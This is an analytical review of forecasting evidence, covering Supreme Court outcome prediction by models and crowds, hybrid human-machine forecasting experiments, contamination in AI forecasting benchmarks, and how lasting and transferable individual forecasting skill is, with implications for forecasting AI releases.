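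The model's lead over the base rate is also small. Stiglitz's figures imply that it predicted "affirm" in only nine cases and was right in seven of them. Its whole advantage over always guessing "reverse" comes from those nine cases, and a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur by chance about 18 percent of the time.

The model's probabilities are better evidence of skill than its number of correct predictions. Its Brier score for cases was 0.16. Someone who knew beforehand that the term's reversal rate would be 73 percent, and gave every case that chance of reversal, would have scored a worse 0.20. The model was right every time it gave an outcome a probability of at least 75 percent.

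Most of the model's advantage came from oral argument data. When Stiglitz retrained the model without it, accuracy fell to 71 percent of cases, slightly below the base-rate rule. Argument data improved predictions by ten points or more for Justices Sotomayor, Jackson and Gorsuch, but hardly at all for Justices Alito, Thomas and Barrett. These results are consistent with Greenhouse's record in 2002 and suggest that new evidence about the case being predicted can improve forecasts more than a better method of analyzing past cases.

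The crowd had an advantage over the model because players could read commentary and revise their predictions until the ruling, whereas the model's predictions were final when oral argument ended. But the model may have benefited from hints of the outcomes in the case summaries. Stiglitz prepared these with other companies' language models, whose training data could have included the 2024 rulings. Stiglitz has also posted live forecasts for the 2025 term, which would avoid this problem.

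General-purpose language models tend to predict too many ideological splits among the justices. *Predicting the Court* (Stillwell and Harrington, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 on every argued case of the 2025 term. The models made this error especially in politically charged cases that the Court then settled on narrow technical grounds. Much of their accuracy on votes came from relying on the justices' usual alignment rather than analyzing the particular case. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

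Next Big Idea Club's *Forget Left vs. Right. Here's What Really Drives the Supreme Court* describes an informal test that points the same way. A popular AI model, given the briefs from the 2024 term, predicted unanimous rulings in 21 percent of cases and 6–3 rulings in 42 percent. In fact 42 percent were unanimous, and Stiglitz's breakdown of the term implies that only about 17 percent were 6–3. A forecaster who has read years of news about a divided Court might well make the same mistake, since agreement gets less coverage.

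Other evidence on AI forecasts is patchy. Stiglitz cites a study by Amit Haim and colleagues in which general-purpose models correctly predicted 76 to 82 percent of cases from the 2023 term, slightly behind the crowd. Those rulings were public by mid-2024, so some models' training data may have included them. Blackman wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Justice Alito* (2026) that an AI agent would now easily beat his team's old algorithm, whose accuracy peaked at about 70 percent, but he gave no figures for the AI.

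The Economist's *How the Supreme Court both checks and empowers Donald Trump* describes SCOTUSbot, a tool that imitates each justice using their votes, speeches and writings. The article calls two earlier versions "reasonably accurate". For the 2025 term, Good Judgment Open's *2025-26 Supreme Court "SCOTUSbot" Forecasting Challenge* (2025) invited the public to compete with AI models on several major cases. The challenge was due to close on July 1, 2026, but no scores from it have been found.

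### Whether a hybrid beats its parts

Selecting and weighting people by their records, the loosest form of hybrid forecasting, improved accuracy here. The typical crowd model got about eight percentage points more cases right than a majority vote of all participants. This is good evidence that a program can find the better forecasters in a crowd, but it does not show that adding a machine's own forecast helps.

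To test that, someone would have to combine an algorithm's forecasts with a crowd's for the same cases and compare the result with each alone. None of these court studies did so, and no published study of that kind has turned up, though one may exist. Katz and colleagues could have run the test, because they had both an algorithm and a crowd. In 2016 they predicted that some blend of experts, crowds and algorithms would probably work best for many problems. In their crowd study a year later, they left out every model that used information about the case itself and left such models for future work.

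The 2002 contest gives some reason to expect a gain from combining experts and models. The experts were better on judicial power and the model on economic cases, so their errors differed to some extent. But a rule of using the experts' forecasts for judicial-power cases and the model's for economic cases would rest on a pattern found afterward in a handful of cases. The pattern also might not have lasted, since in 2024 Stiglitz's model got 11 of 12 judicial-power cases right without help from experts.

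The results from the 2024 term are less encouraging. Stiglitz groups 54 of the cases by final vote, and the language model and the crowd had trouble with the same groups.

| Final vote | Cases | Model right | Crowd right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9–0 | 23 | 20 | 20 |
| 8–1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 7–2 | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| 6–3 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| 6–2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5–4 | 8 | 6 | 6 |

The two may have missed different cases within each row despite their equal totals, in which case combining their forecasts could still help. But they share much of their evidence. The winner of that term's contest, a master's student from Russia with no legal training, told Blackman that he relies mainly on oral argument, which is also where the model gets most of its advantage.

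Combining the model with the crowd would also require probabilities, because yes-or-no predictions tie whenever the two disagree. With probabilities, the combined forecast could follow the crowd when the crowd is confident and the model's estimate is near 50 percent. Stiglitz's model already produces probabilities. For the crowd, the share of players who predict a reversal could be a starting point, but someone would have to check it against past results, since 80 percent agreement among players does not mean an 80 percent chance of reversal.

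### Which cases are hard

Stiglitz's model did worst on criminal procedure, with 6 of 10 cases right, followed by economic disputes, with 12 of 16. It got all eight civil rights cases and all three due process cases right. There are too few cases to rank the areas of law firmly.

An area of law may be hard to predict because the law is unsettled or because the model has learned too little about it. Stiglitz also points out that people facing prison have reason to pursue weak or unusual arguments, whereas a company with an equally weak case would probably settle. Criminal cases may therefore look unpredictable because of which disputes reach the Court.

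Both the model and the crowd forecast 6–3 rulings better than 7–2 ones, which suggests that a close vote is a poor sign of how hard a case is to forecast. Many 6–3 rulings divide the Court's six conservatives from its three liberals, so a forecaster who recognizes a political dispute can often name the winner. In a technical dispute about a statute, the justices may have no firm view beforehand and can be persuaded. They may also agree on a procedural point that nobody outside the Court thought important. The contest winner, too, found technical statutory cases harder to forecast than famous constitutional ones.

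This helps explain why the model got 90 percent of June rulings right, compared with 67 percent of those from March to May. The Court tends to leave its most controversial cases until the end of the term. According to Stiglitz, these cases are controversial because they divide people along well-known lines, which a model trained on past votes can easily recognize. More of the June rulings may also have been reversals, which the model tends to predict anyway. Forecasters cannot use the finding directly, because nobody knows at oral argument which month the Court will rule.

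When the evidence in a case was weak, the model fell back on the base rate. It correctly predicted only one of six unanimous rulings that affirmed the lower court, and it missed both 5–4 rulings that affirmed. Falling back on the base rate is sensible on average, but it produces errors in the cases where a forecast would add information beyond the base rate.

A justice's usual voting pattern can also mislead when a case brings two of their usual positions into conflict. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, about a Texas law that made pornographic websites check visitors' ages, the model predicted that Justices Thomas and Alito would oppose the law, perhaps because they had often used free-speech arguments against regulation, but they voted to uphold it. Oral argument can mislead too. Feldman (2026), in *How Statistically Predictable Were 2025/2026 Term Supreme Court Argued Case Outcomes?*,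 gives the example of *Chatrie v. United States*, a case about police access to phone location records. After oral argument, the Associated Press reported that the Court seemed inclined to allow the practice. The Court then ruled 6–3 that obtaining the records was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts police searches.

Cases in which the Court departs from its own precedent are the hardest to forecast. Stiglitz thinks a model trained on earlier rulings would probably have predicted defeat for the families who challenged school segregation in *Brown v. Board of Education* in 1954. The Court had avoided the question only a few years before, and even Thurgood Marshall, the lawyer who led the challenge, doubted that the justices were ready. A forecast that combined past rulings with expert opinion could therefore have given the wrong outcome a high probability.

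### Courts and AI releases

Court forecasters can learn from a long series of decisions by the same few people. The 2002 model used 628 rulings by the same nine justices, and Stiglitz used about 9,000 votes from a group that changed slowly. A new AI model is more like a new court, because its developer has deliberately changed it from the previous one. The random forest's recent results show that past patterns can become less useful for prediction even with justices.

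Court rulings also pose simpler questions than AI behavior does. Nearly every ruling reduces to "affirm" or "reverse", and both outcomes are common enough to give forecasters regular practice with each. A developer often needs to know whether a failure will appear twice or two hundred times in 100,000 replies, so a forecaster who correctly predicts that the failure will occur can still be wrong about its frequency by a factor of a hundred.

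Finally, the Court supplies dozens of results a year. Bomboy (2026), in *The Supreme Court in Review*, counts 59 cases heard in the 2025 term, and every forecaster learns each ruling on the same day. Several terms of results were enough to identify better players, but one term was not enough to distinguish a forecaster who is right 82 percent of the time from one who is right 76 percent of the time. A developer can collect results faster by running many tests on each release, but those results tend to be correlated.

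The rule that worked best for the FantasySCOTUS crowd required a record of at least five earlier cases, which a keen player could build within weeks. If each forecast covers a whole AI release and a company makes four releases a year, a forecaster would need more than a year to build the same record, and the company might change its training methods several times in that period.

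## Experiments on systems that join people and machines

Researchers who forecast world events have come closer than the court studies to comparing a hybrid with people alone and models alone. The largest test was the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, set it up to find out whether machine models could improve on a crowd's forecasts. SAGE competed in the second round, from April to November 2019.

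### SAGE

The round had 398 questions about politics, disease, finance and science, such as the future price of oil. Each question offered two to five possible outcomes and stayed open for 87 days on average. The forecasters came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for paid tasks, and earned $20 a week for making at least five forecasts. SAGE had 547 forecasters. The organizers ran a control group of 538 on a separate platform without charts or machine forecasts.

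SAGE's machine forecasts were most useful on the roughly 45 percent of questions that asked about a regularly recorded number, such as a country's interest rate. A program read the question, found the past figures and extended the series. It mainly used ARIMA, a standard statistical method that predicts the next value from recent values and recent prediction errors. The rules barred the team from tuning models by hand, and new data sources sometimes appeared only hours before the questions opened. For elections, resignations and other events without such a series, Benjamin and colleagues tried other models, but these covered very few questions or forecast poorly.

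The team randomly assigned its forecasters to three versions of the website. One showed past figures and news articles, another added the ARIMA forecast, and the last also let people change the model or the range of data it used. People rarely made those changes. Seeing a machine forecast did little to help the typical forecaster, and the control group had better average and median scores than any of the three SAGE groups. Only skilled forecasters seemed to benefit from the machine forecasts. Benjamin and colleagues think this suggests that people need some expertise to know when a machine forecast is worth using.

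To merge the forecasts, SAGE kept the newest 40 percent on each question and gave more weight to the most recent of these. It also gave more weight to people who had good records, updated often in small steps or wrote detailed reasons. It then added the machine forecast, which counted as much as eight average forecasters on questions with a data series and as much as four on other questions.

The best version of SAGE had a Brier score of 0.3065 on the 0-to-2 scale, against 0.3398 for the best method that used only the control group, an improvement of about 10 percent. Little of that gain came from merging in machine forecasts. SAGE's best version also used the control group's forecasts, so it drew on about twice as many people. The team later analyzed where the gain came from. SAGE's way of weighting people accounted for 31 percent, adding SAGE's own forecasters brought the total to 97 percent,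 and adding the machine forecasts supplied the last 3 percent. Some of SAGE's forecasters had seen machine forecasts, which may have improved their own, but the trial can't separate that effect from the benefit of having 547 more people.

When the comparison is limited to questions for which SAGE's strongest machine model had a forecast, crowds who could see machine forecasts had Brier scores 6 percent better than crowds who could not. Merging in the machine's forecast improved the score by another 2 to 3 percent. Neither effect was statistically significant by itself.

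These gains look small given how well the two sources seemed to complement each other. On 153 questions, the best machine model beat the average human forecast and came slightly behind the best weighted crowd. The correlation between the model's scores and the crowd's across questions was only 0.3, so they tended to do badly on different questions. One likely reason for the small gains is that the machine often had little influence, even after SAGE dropped the older forecasts. It was weighted as eight forecasters, while participants made an average of about 380 forecasts per question.

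Adding the machine's forecasts helped more when there were fewer human forecasters. Benjamin and colleagues deleted forecasters at random to imitate a crowd spread over many more questions, and the combined forecast got worse more slowly when it included the machine. They see this as the main advantage of a hybrid, because the same number of people can cover more questions.

The team also looked for a way to tell in advance which questions suited the machine. Neither the topic nor the features of the data was a clear guide. Late in the season, a program trained on past results did only slightly better than chance at picking out the machine forecasts that would beat the crowd. Many of the machine's worst failures came from faulty data rather than the choice of model, and the team concluded that it should have covered fewer questions and checked the data more carefully.

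### A vote between two people and a machine

*The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler procedure for yes/no decisions. A person and a machine each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, their answer is final; otherwise, a second person decides. The outcome is the same as a majority vote among the two people and the machine, but the second person often doesn't need to decide.

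Suppose each person is right with probability p and the machine with probability m, and all the decisions are independent. The tree is then right with probability

pm + p²(1 − m) + p(1 − p)m

The first term covers cases in which the first person and the machine are both right. The second covers cases in which both people are right and the machine is wrong. The third covers cases in which the first person is wrong, but the second person and the machine are right. The table applies the formula to a machine that is right 80 percent of the time.

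| Accuracy of each person | Vote of three people | Machine alone | Confirmation tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 57% | 80% | 70% |
| 65% | 72% | 80% | 79% |
| 75% | 84% | 80% | 86% |

The tree is more accurate than the vote in every row because it replaces one person with a more accurate machine, but it is more accurate than the machine alone only in the last row. The tree overrules the machine only when both people disagree with it. If each person is right with probability p and the machine with probability m, this rule corrects an error with probability p²(1 − m) and introduces one with probability (1 − p)²m. People who are right 65 percent of the time correct the machine in 8.5 percent of cases and wrongly overrule it in 9.8 percent. At 75 percent accuracy, they correct it in 11.3 percent and wrongly overrule it in 5 percent.

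The tree therefore does better than the machine only when the machine's odds of being right are lower than the square of a person's odds. If people are right 65 percent of the time, the machine's accuracy must be below about 78 percent. This limit is lower if people tend to make the same mistakes, because two people who disagree with the machine are then more likely to both be wrong.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree on six existing datasets: two on skin cancer diagnosis, two on forecasting world events, and one each on spotting deepfake videos and predicting whether defendants would be arrested again. In all six, the tree was more accurate than a vote of three people, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, and used 28 to 44 percent fewer human decisions. It also beat votes of 15 people. However, the machine alone was more accurate than the tree in every dataset, though an organization might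 still want a person to approve each decision.

One of the forecasting datasets came from the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, where the best weighted crowd had slightly outperformed the same machine model. That result is compatible with the one from Berger and colleagues, who used only 52 questions, rounded every probability to yes or no, and counted people's votes regardless of their track records. Whether the machine is the stronger source can therefore depend on how well the crowd is organized.

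### How often combinations beat the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), but 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone. A company that compares people using an AI only with unaided staff could therefore report a large improvement even though the AI alone would be more accurate.

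When people were more accurate than the AI, the combination did better than people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was more accurate, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. SAGE and the confirmation tree fit this pattern, since the weighted crowd did slightly better than the machine in SAGE, and the machine did better than the people in all six of the tree's datasets.

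In most of the pooled experiments, a person saw an AI's suggestion and then made the final decision. People sometimes follow bad advice and reject good advice. A formula that merges separate forecasts would avoid this problem, so the average loss of 0.23 is weak evidence about merging by formula. But the confirmation tree collected its decisions separately and still did worse than the machine, so avoiding bad use of advice is not enough to ensure that a combination beats the machine alone.

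### Language models as the machine partner

SAGE's models could extend a data series but were little help in forecasting a leadership contest or a peace negotiation. A language model can read the news and forecast almost any question, so it could be used in the half of the competition where SAGE's models did badly.

*AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater. Several copies of a language model search for news and forecast independently. Another copy looks for disagreements among them and searches further to resolve those disagreements. A final step moves the probability toward 0 or 1, because the models tend to be too cautious.

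The team combined this system's forecasts with prices from prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract that pays $1 and sells for 30 cents implies a probability of about 30 percent. The table gives Brier scores on the 0-to-1 scale for the market price, the AI and a weighted average of the two. For each question, the team fitted the weights on data that excluded that question.

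| Questions | Market price | AIA Forecaster | Combined | Weight on the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,610, from heavily traded markets | 0.111 | 0.126 | 0.106 | 0.33 |
| 76, from ForecastBench | 0.097 | 0.075 | 0.079 | 0.87 |

In the heavily traded markets, the AI was less accurate than the market price, but combining the two improved on the price alone by about 4 percent. This is one of the clearest cases of a combination being more accurate than either of its parts, though the 1,610 questions come from only 322 markets, each sampled on five dates. On the ForecastBench questions, the AI was much more accurate than the price, and adding the price made its forecast slightly worse.

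When a language model is tested on past events, its searches may turn up the outcome. Alur and colleagues estimate that about 1.65 percent of search results contained information from after the forecast date, but removing the suspect forecasts barely changed the score. They also tested the system on live markets, where no leak was possible. On the 64 markets that closed in time, it scored 0.100, against 0.111 for the market price, but the sample is too small to show a real difference.

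Language models have improved since then. ForecastBench compares them with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems, led by one from Cassi AI, were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters' median forecast. But the superforecasters had made their forecasts in 2024, on different questions, so the institute adjusted for the difficulty of each set. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that comparing AI systems with people's forecasts from two years earlier is not a live competition. Good Judgment has a commercial interest because it sells superforecasters' services, but the institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new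 superforecaster round for fall 2026.

Metaculus compares people and machines more directly by having professional forecasters and AI bots answer the same questions in the same season. The score is 100 times the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that the two teams gave to what happened. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, down from 20 a year earlier. Chance could easily explain the 0.26-point gap. Individual professionals still took the top four places and six of the top ten.

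In late August, AI agents held five of the top ten places in another Metaculus contest, the 2026 summer cup, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). De Neufville works with a company that makes one such agent, but a year earlier he had argued that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters.

These results cover ordinary questions about world events. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) notes that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions in a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year earlier. Many questions about a candidate model are conditional, such as how often it will make up facts if the developer gives it a web browser. Alexander also writes that both AI systems and top human forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. Someone who forecasts elections accurately may therefore do poorly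 on AI releases.

### When the model has already read the crowd's forecast

Comparing an AI with a crowd is misleading if the AI has seen the crowd's forecast. Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and models on its main leaderboard can see the market forecast for each question from about ten days before their own forecast is due. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that GPT-4.5 scored best of any language model on these questions. Its forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market forecasts in its prompt, and in 26 of 122 cases it submitted exactly the same number.

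An AI can score well by copying an accurate crowd, without showing any forecasting skill. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of ForecastBench's data, calculates that submitting the market price given in the prompt would score about 71 on the benchmark's index, where 100 is perfect and always answering 50 percent scores 50. The benchmark's own test models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Nearly all of their apparent skill therefore came from the price, and copying it exactly would have scored higher.

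Dominus also compared 527 entries with the market price on the day forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer than the one in the prompt, so it was a slightly harder standard than copying the prompt's price. Of these entries, 442 were significantly less accurate than the newer price, and none was significantly more accurate after correcting for the number of tests. A Cassi system and the superforecasters, who had also seen the market price, came closest to beating it.

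When a model copies the crowd's forecast, combining the two forecasts counts the same evidence twice. The confirmation tree's ForecastBench results may have a milder form of this problem, because Berger and colleagues used a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that received the market forecasts in its prompts.

Contamination may also explain why the market price did not improve the AIA Forecaster on the 76 ForecastBench questions. Alur and colleagues report elsewhere that the system scored 0.085 on these questions without the price and 0.075 with it. If the 0.075 in their combination test came from the version that was given the price, adding the price again could hardly have helped much.

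Removing the crowd's forecast from the prompt only partly solves the problem, because an AI that can search the web may still find it. Alur and colleagues blocked the largest prediction markets in some of their tests, but an AI could still find the odds quoted in a news article. Metaculus takes the safer approach of keeping the professionals' forecasts private until the bots have submitted theirs.

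### When combining helped

Combining worked best when the two sources were similarly accurate. As the confirmation tree shows, a second opinion can make the result worse when one source is much less accurate than the other. The same thing happens when only machines are combined. In the summer Metaculus round, a team of all 274 bots scored 12.08 points per question below the professionals, while the ten best bots nearly matched them. Most of the additional bots were weaker, and there were enough of them to make the combined forecast worse.

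Combining sources also helps only if they make different errors, although the difference can be fairly small. The scores from the heavily traded markets imply a correlation of about 0.8 between the AI's errors and the market's. Much of that correlation is unavoidable because both were forecasting the same uncertain outcomes. The remaining differences were enough for a gain of 4 percent from combining the two, which would not have occurred if the AI had been copying the market price.

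In theory, adding a weaker source never hurts if the weights are right, because its weight can be zero. The losses came from procedures that could not set the right weights. The confirmation tree gives each of its three votes equal weight, however accurate the machine is. The 76 ForecastBench questions were too few to narrow the AI's weight beyond a range of 0.42 to 1, and combining forecasts with the estimated weights did worse than using the AI alone.

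With 1,610 questions, fitted weights helped, but they may not have been necessary. The published scores imply that a plain average of the AI and the market price would have scored about 0.107, better than either source alone and close to the 0.106 from fitted weights. But a forecaster needs past results to know whether two sources are similar enough to weight equally.

SAGE had the same difficulty at the start of its season, when few questions had resolved. Its more complex ways of combining forecasts mostly did worse than the simple ones, and the team could compare its machine models reliably only after months of results. An AI developer would have even less data, so it could miss a large gap in accuracy between its staff and its statistical model.

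## Whether individual forecasting skill lasts and transfers

Giving good forecasters more weight improves a hybrid forecast only if accurate forecasters stay accurate. Selecting players by their records made the FantasySCOTUS crowd's predictions more accurate, but those players were predicting the same court term after term. An AI developer needs forecasters whose skill lasts from one release to the next, and it may also have to choose them by their records in another subject, such as elections.

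### The Good Judgment Project

Much of the evidence on lasting skill comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers for a forecasting tournament IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. The volunteers gave probabilities for political and economic events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by the end of 2011, and could update them until the question closed. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the first two years. After 85 questions closed in the first year, the team took the five best scorers from each of 12 experimental groups and put these 60 people in five elite teams. These superforecasters, roughly the top 2 percent, beat every other group by a wide margin in the second year, when another 114 questions closed.

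About 70 percent of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, which takes the figure from Philip Tetlock's book *Superforecasting*. The correlation between one year's accuracy and the next year's was 0.65 across all the project's forecasters.

Other analyses of the project found less persistence. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) reports correlations of 0.37 and 0.44 between people's leaderboard ranks in consecutive seasons. For volunteers who traded in the project's prediction markets, where earnings determined rank, the correlations were only 0.25 and 0.18. Differences in samples and scoring may explain why these figures are lower than 0.65. All four correlations are positive, so past records help predict later performance, but ranking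 people by market earnings is a poor way to select forecasters.

### How much of a lead remains

When the correlation between forecasters' scores in two years is below 1, those who did unusually well in the first year will on average do less well in the second. This regression to the mean happens because luck contributed to the first year's scores. If scores are equally spread out in both years, a forecaster's expected lead over the average in the second year is their first-year lead multiplied by the correlation.

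Suppose forecasters have an average Brier score of 0.20 on the 0-to-1 scale, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and one person scores 0.10, a lead of two standard deviations. If the correlation between one year's scores and the next is 0.6, that person's expected lead next year is 0.06, for a score of 0.14. If the correlation is 0.45, the expected score is about 0.155. A developer that sets weights from last year's raw scores will give the leader too much influence, and should shrink every lead first.

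If scores follow a normal distribution, the top 2 percent of forecasters score on average 2.4 standard deviations above the mean. If scores correlate at 0.6 from one year to the next, the same group would average about 1.45 standard deviations above the mean the next year, which is still better than roughly 93 percent of forecasters. But even with a correlation of 0.65, only about a quarter of the group would finish in the top 2 percent again.

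Many more superforecasters than that, 70 percent, kept their status, and Mellers and colleagues found no regression to the mean in the second year. One likely reason is that the superforecasters now worked in elite teams, which may have improved their accuracy by about as much as luck had raised their earlier scores. Keeping the status may also have required less than finishing in the top 2 percent.

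### Talent, training and effort

The project assigned most people other than the superforecasters to training and teams at random, so the effect of each can be estimated. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to look for reference classes, average several estimates and avoid overconfidence. The table gives second-year scores, on the 0-to-2 scale, for forecasts made in the middle two weeks of a question.

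| Group | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| Working alone, no training | 0.39 |
| Working alone, trained | 0.36 |
| In a team, no training | 0.32 |
| In a team, trained | 0.28 |
| Superforecasters in elite teams | 0.19 |

*Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters as a Method of Improving Probabilistic Predictions* concludes that superforecasters are "partly discovered and partly created". Training and teamwork together improved the score by 0.11, and the superforecasters did better by another 0.09. That 0.09 combines talent with the benefit of talented teammates. The two can't be separated because the researchers put all 60 top performers in elite teams, leaving none in ordinary teams for comparison. The averages are also rough, because people chose which questions to answer.

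Atanasov and Himmelstein analyzed 515 of the project's forecasters who worked alone and found that those who updated often, and in small steps, tended to be more accurate. How often each person updated was also extremely stable, with a correlation of 0.98 between two random halves of the questions they answered. Part of what looks like lasting talent may therefore be a habit of following the news. That habit is less useful to a developer that collects a single forecast just before release. When Atanasov and Himmelstein scored only first forecasts, the correlation in accuracy between the two halves was 0.68, compared with 0.83 for last forecasts.

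Test scores and credentials were much less useful for finding good forecasters. Accuracy had a correlation of 0.27 with intelligence test scores and 0.10 with political knowledge test scores. Having an advanced degree made almost no difference, and people's ratings of their own expertise had a correlation of 0.00 with accuracy.

### How many questions it takes

When Atanasov and Himmelstein scored all of a person's forecasts, the correlation between the two halves was 0.74. Each half contained about 21 questions on average. This makes it possible to estimate how quickly luck averages out. If every question adds the same amount of independent information, the share of a lead that reflects skill after n questions is

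n / (n + k)

This is a form of the Spearman–Brown formula, which psychologists use to work out how long a test needs to be. If the share is 0.74 at about 21 questions, k is roughly 7.5. The last column of the table also assumes that skill and luck are normally distributed.

| Resolved questions | Share of a lead that reflects skill | Chance that the higher scorer of two people is really better |
|---|---|---|
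| 5 | 40% | 72% |
| 10 | 57% | 77% |
| 20 | 73% | 82% |
| 50 | 87% | 88% |
| 100 | 93% | 91% |

Twenty questions are enough to separate the stronger forecasters in a crowd from the weaker ones with reasonable confidence, but finding the few best takes 50 to 100. Atanasov and Himmelstein recommend at least 100 questions and thousands of forecasters when resources allow. Selecting only the top few also risks picking people who exaggerate every probability. They usually score badly, but in a large crowd a few of them will get lucky and finish near the top.

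A developer would probably need more questions than the table suggests, because results from the same release tend to be correlated. Asking more questions in one season also can't show whether someone will forecast as well in the next. Suppose skill accounts for 87 percent of the variation in each season's scores, as with 50 questions, and the correlation between the two seasons' scores is 0.45. The correlation between people's underlying skill in the two seasons is then about 0.45/0.87, or 0.52. Skill may change because people lose interest or because the new questions suit different forecasters. Recent results should therefore count for more than old ones, which leaves a developer with even less usable data.

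### Finding skill before questions resolve

One way around the shortage of results is to score people against the crowd. Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho (2021), in *Proxy Scores as a Real Time Forecaster Evaluation Tool*, acknowledge that past accuracy predicts future accuracy better than anything else, but it is available only after questions resolve. A proxy score is the squared distance between a person's forecast p and the crowd's combined forecast c, so an organizer can calculate it the same day. If c is the true chance of the event, the person's expected Brier score is

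c(1 − p)² + (1 − c)p² = (p − c)² + c(1 − c)

The last term is the same for everyone, so ranking people by their distance from the crowd gives the same order as ranking them by expected accuracy.

Proxy scores predict accuracy fairly well for world events. In Atanasov and Himmelstein's data, proxy scores from people's first forecasts on one half of their questions correlated at 0.52 with their accuracy on the other half. Proxy scores on current questions also helped identify accurate people when results from earlier questions were available. *The Wisdom of Many in Few* reports that a small group chosen for closeness to the consensus, or even one such person, can be about as accurate as a much larger crowd. Using so few people would save a developer money, but people chosen because they agree with the crowd are unlikely to correct its mistakes.

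Proxy scoring can pick the wrong people when the consensus is wrong. Suppose the true chance that a candidate model will make up facts more often than its predecessor is 60 percent, but the crowd says 10. Someone who also says 10 percent gets a perfect proxy score of 0, while someone who correctly says 60 gets a penalty of 0.25. The first forecaster's expected Brier score is 0.49 and the second's is 0.24, so the proxy score ranks the worse forecaster first. Pfänder, De Courson and Mercier (2025), in *How wise is the crowd*, use simulations to argue that agreement is a sign of competence when people's estimates are independent and unbiased. Forecasters who all extrapolate from the same earlier AI releases may meet neither condition. If they can see the crowd's forecast, they can also get a good proxy score by copying it, as some language models did with market prices.

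Scientific American's *Hive Mind* points out that when a question needs specialized knowledge, an uninformed majority can outvote the experts in a crowd. The "surprisingly popular" method, which MIT researchers helped develop, is a different approach, designed to find informed minorities. People give their own answer and guess what others will answer, and the method selects the answer that is more common than the crowd expected. If 30 percent of testers say a new tool will cause a particular failure, but testers on average expected only 10 percent to say so, the method selects "yes". The reasoning is that people with unusual knowledge often know that others lack it. The method can't help with a novel failure that nobody in the crowd has any evidence about.

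Contribution scores, which Atanasov and Himmelstein also describe, measure how much less accurate the crowd becomes when one person is removed. If 19 of 20 equally skilled forecasters always give the same answer, the twentieth may have information that the others lack. A contribution score can reveal this, while an ordinary accuracy score would not. Contribution scores also suit a hybrid better than accuracy scores do, because a person who merely repeats the statistical model adds nothing to the hybrid. However, they can be calculated only for questions that have resolved.

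A short test would avoid the wait. *The Forecasting Proficiency Test* presents a one-hour test that explains 75 percent of the variance in forecasters' accuracy. This is very high, because no test can explain the part of people's scores that comes from luck. With 21 questions per person, any test could explain at most about 74 percent, so reaching 75 percent requires either more questions per person or a correction for luck. If the result holds up, such a test would be a better way to choose new forecasters than asking about their expertise, though a developer would still have to check that it works for questions about AI.

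### From world events to AI

Forecasters of world politics who did well on one region or type of question tended to do well on others, according to research on the Good Judgment Project quoted by AI Impacts. Tetlock's earlier study of political experts found weaker links. Atanasov and Himmelstein report a correlation of 0.39 between experts' calibration inside and outside their specialty, and 0.31 for their ability to tell cases apart. They also caution that there is little evidence on individual skill outside geopolitics and economics.

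The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and pandemics. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that, on the first 38 questions to resolve, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field, and both did much better than a sample of educated members of the public.

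Experts did better than superforecasters on AI progress. Across four measures, including whether an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of only 24.6 percent, compared with 9.7 percent for superforecasters. The superforecasters put the chance of the Olympiad result at 2.3 percent, so a proxy score based on their consensus would have penalized anyone who expected it.

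The specialists' advantage may not mean that they understood AI better. All four outcomes depended on AI improving quickly, so they provide little more evidence than one outcome would, and anyone who expected fast progress would have scored well. Climate experts were also more optimistic than superforecasters about technology in their field, but their optimism made them less accurate. They expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts' forecasts of the cost of green hydrogen were also less accurate. Specialists may expect more progress in their own field, which makes their forecasts more accurate when progress is fast.

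How the organizer combined forecasts mattered more than which group they came from. Taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, while the most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations. Individual forecasters in both groups did not beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. The median did not clearly beat the trend rule either. A developer would therefore probably gain more from combining several people's forecasts with a trend than from choosing between specialists and superforecasters.

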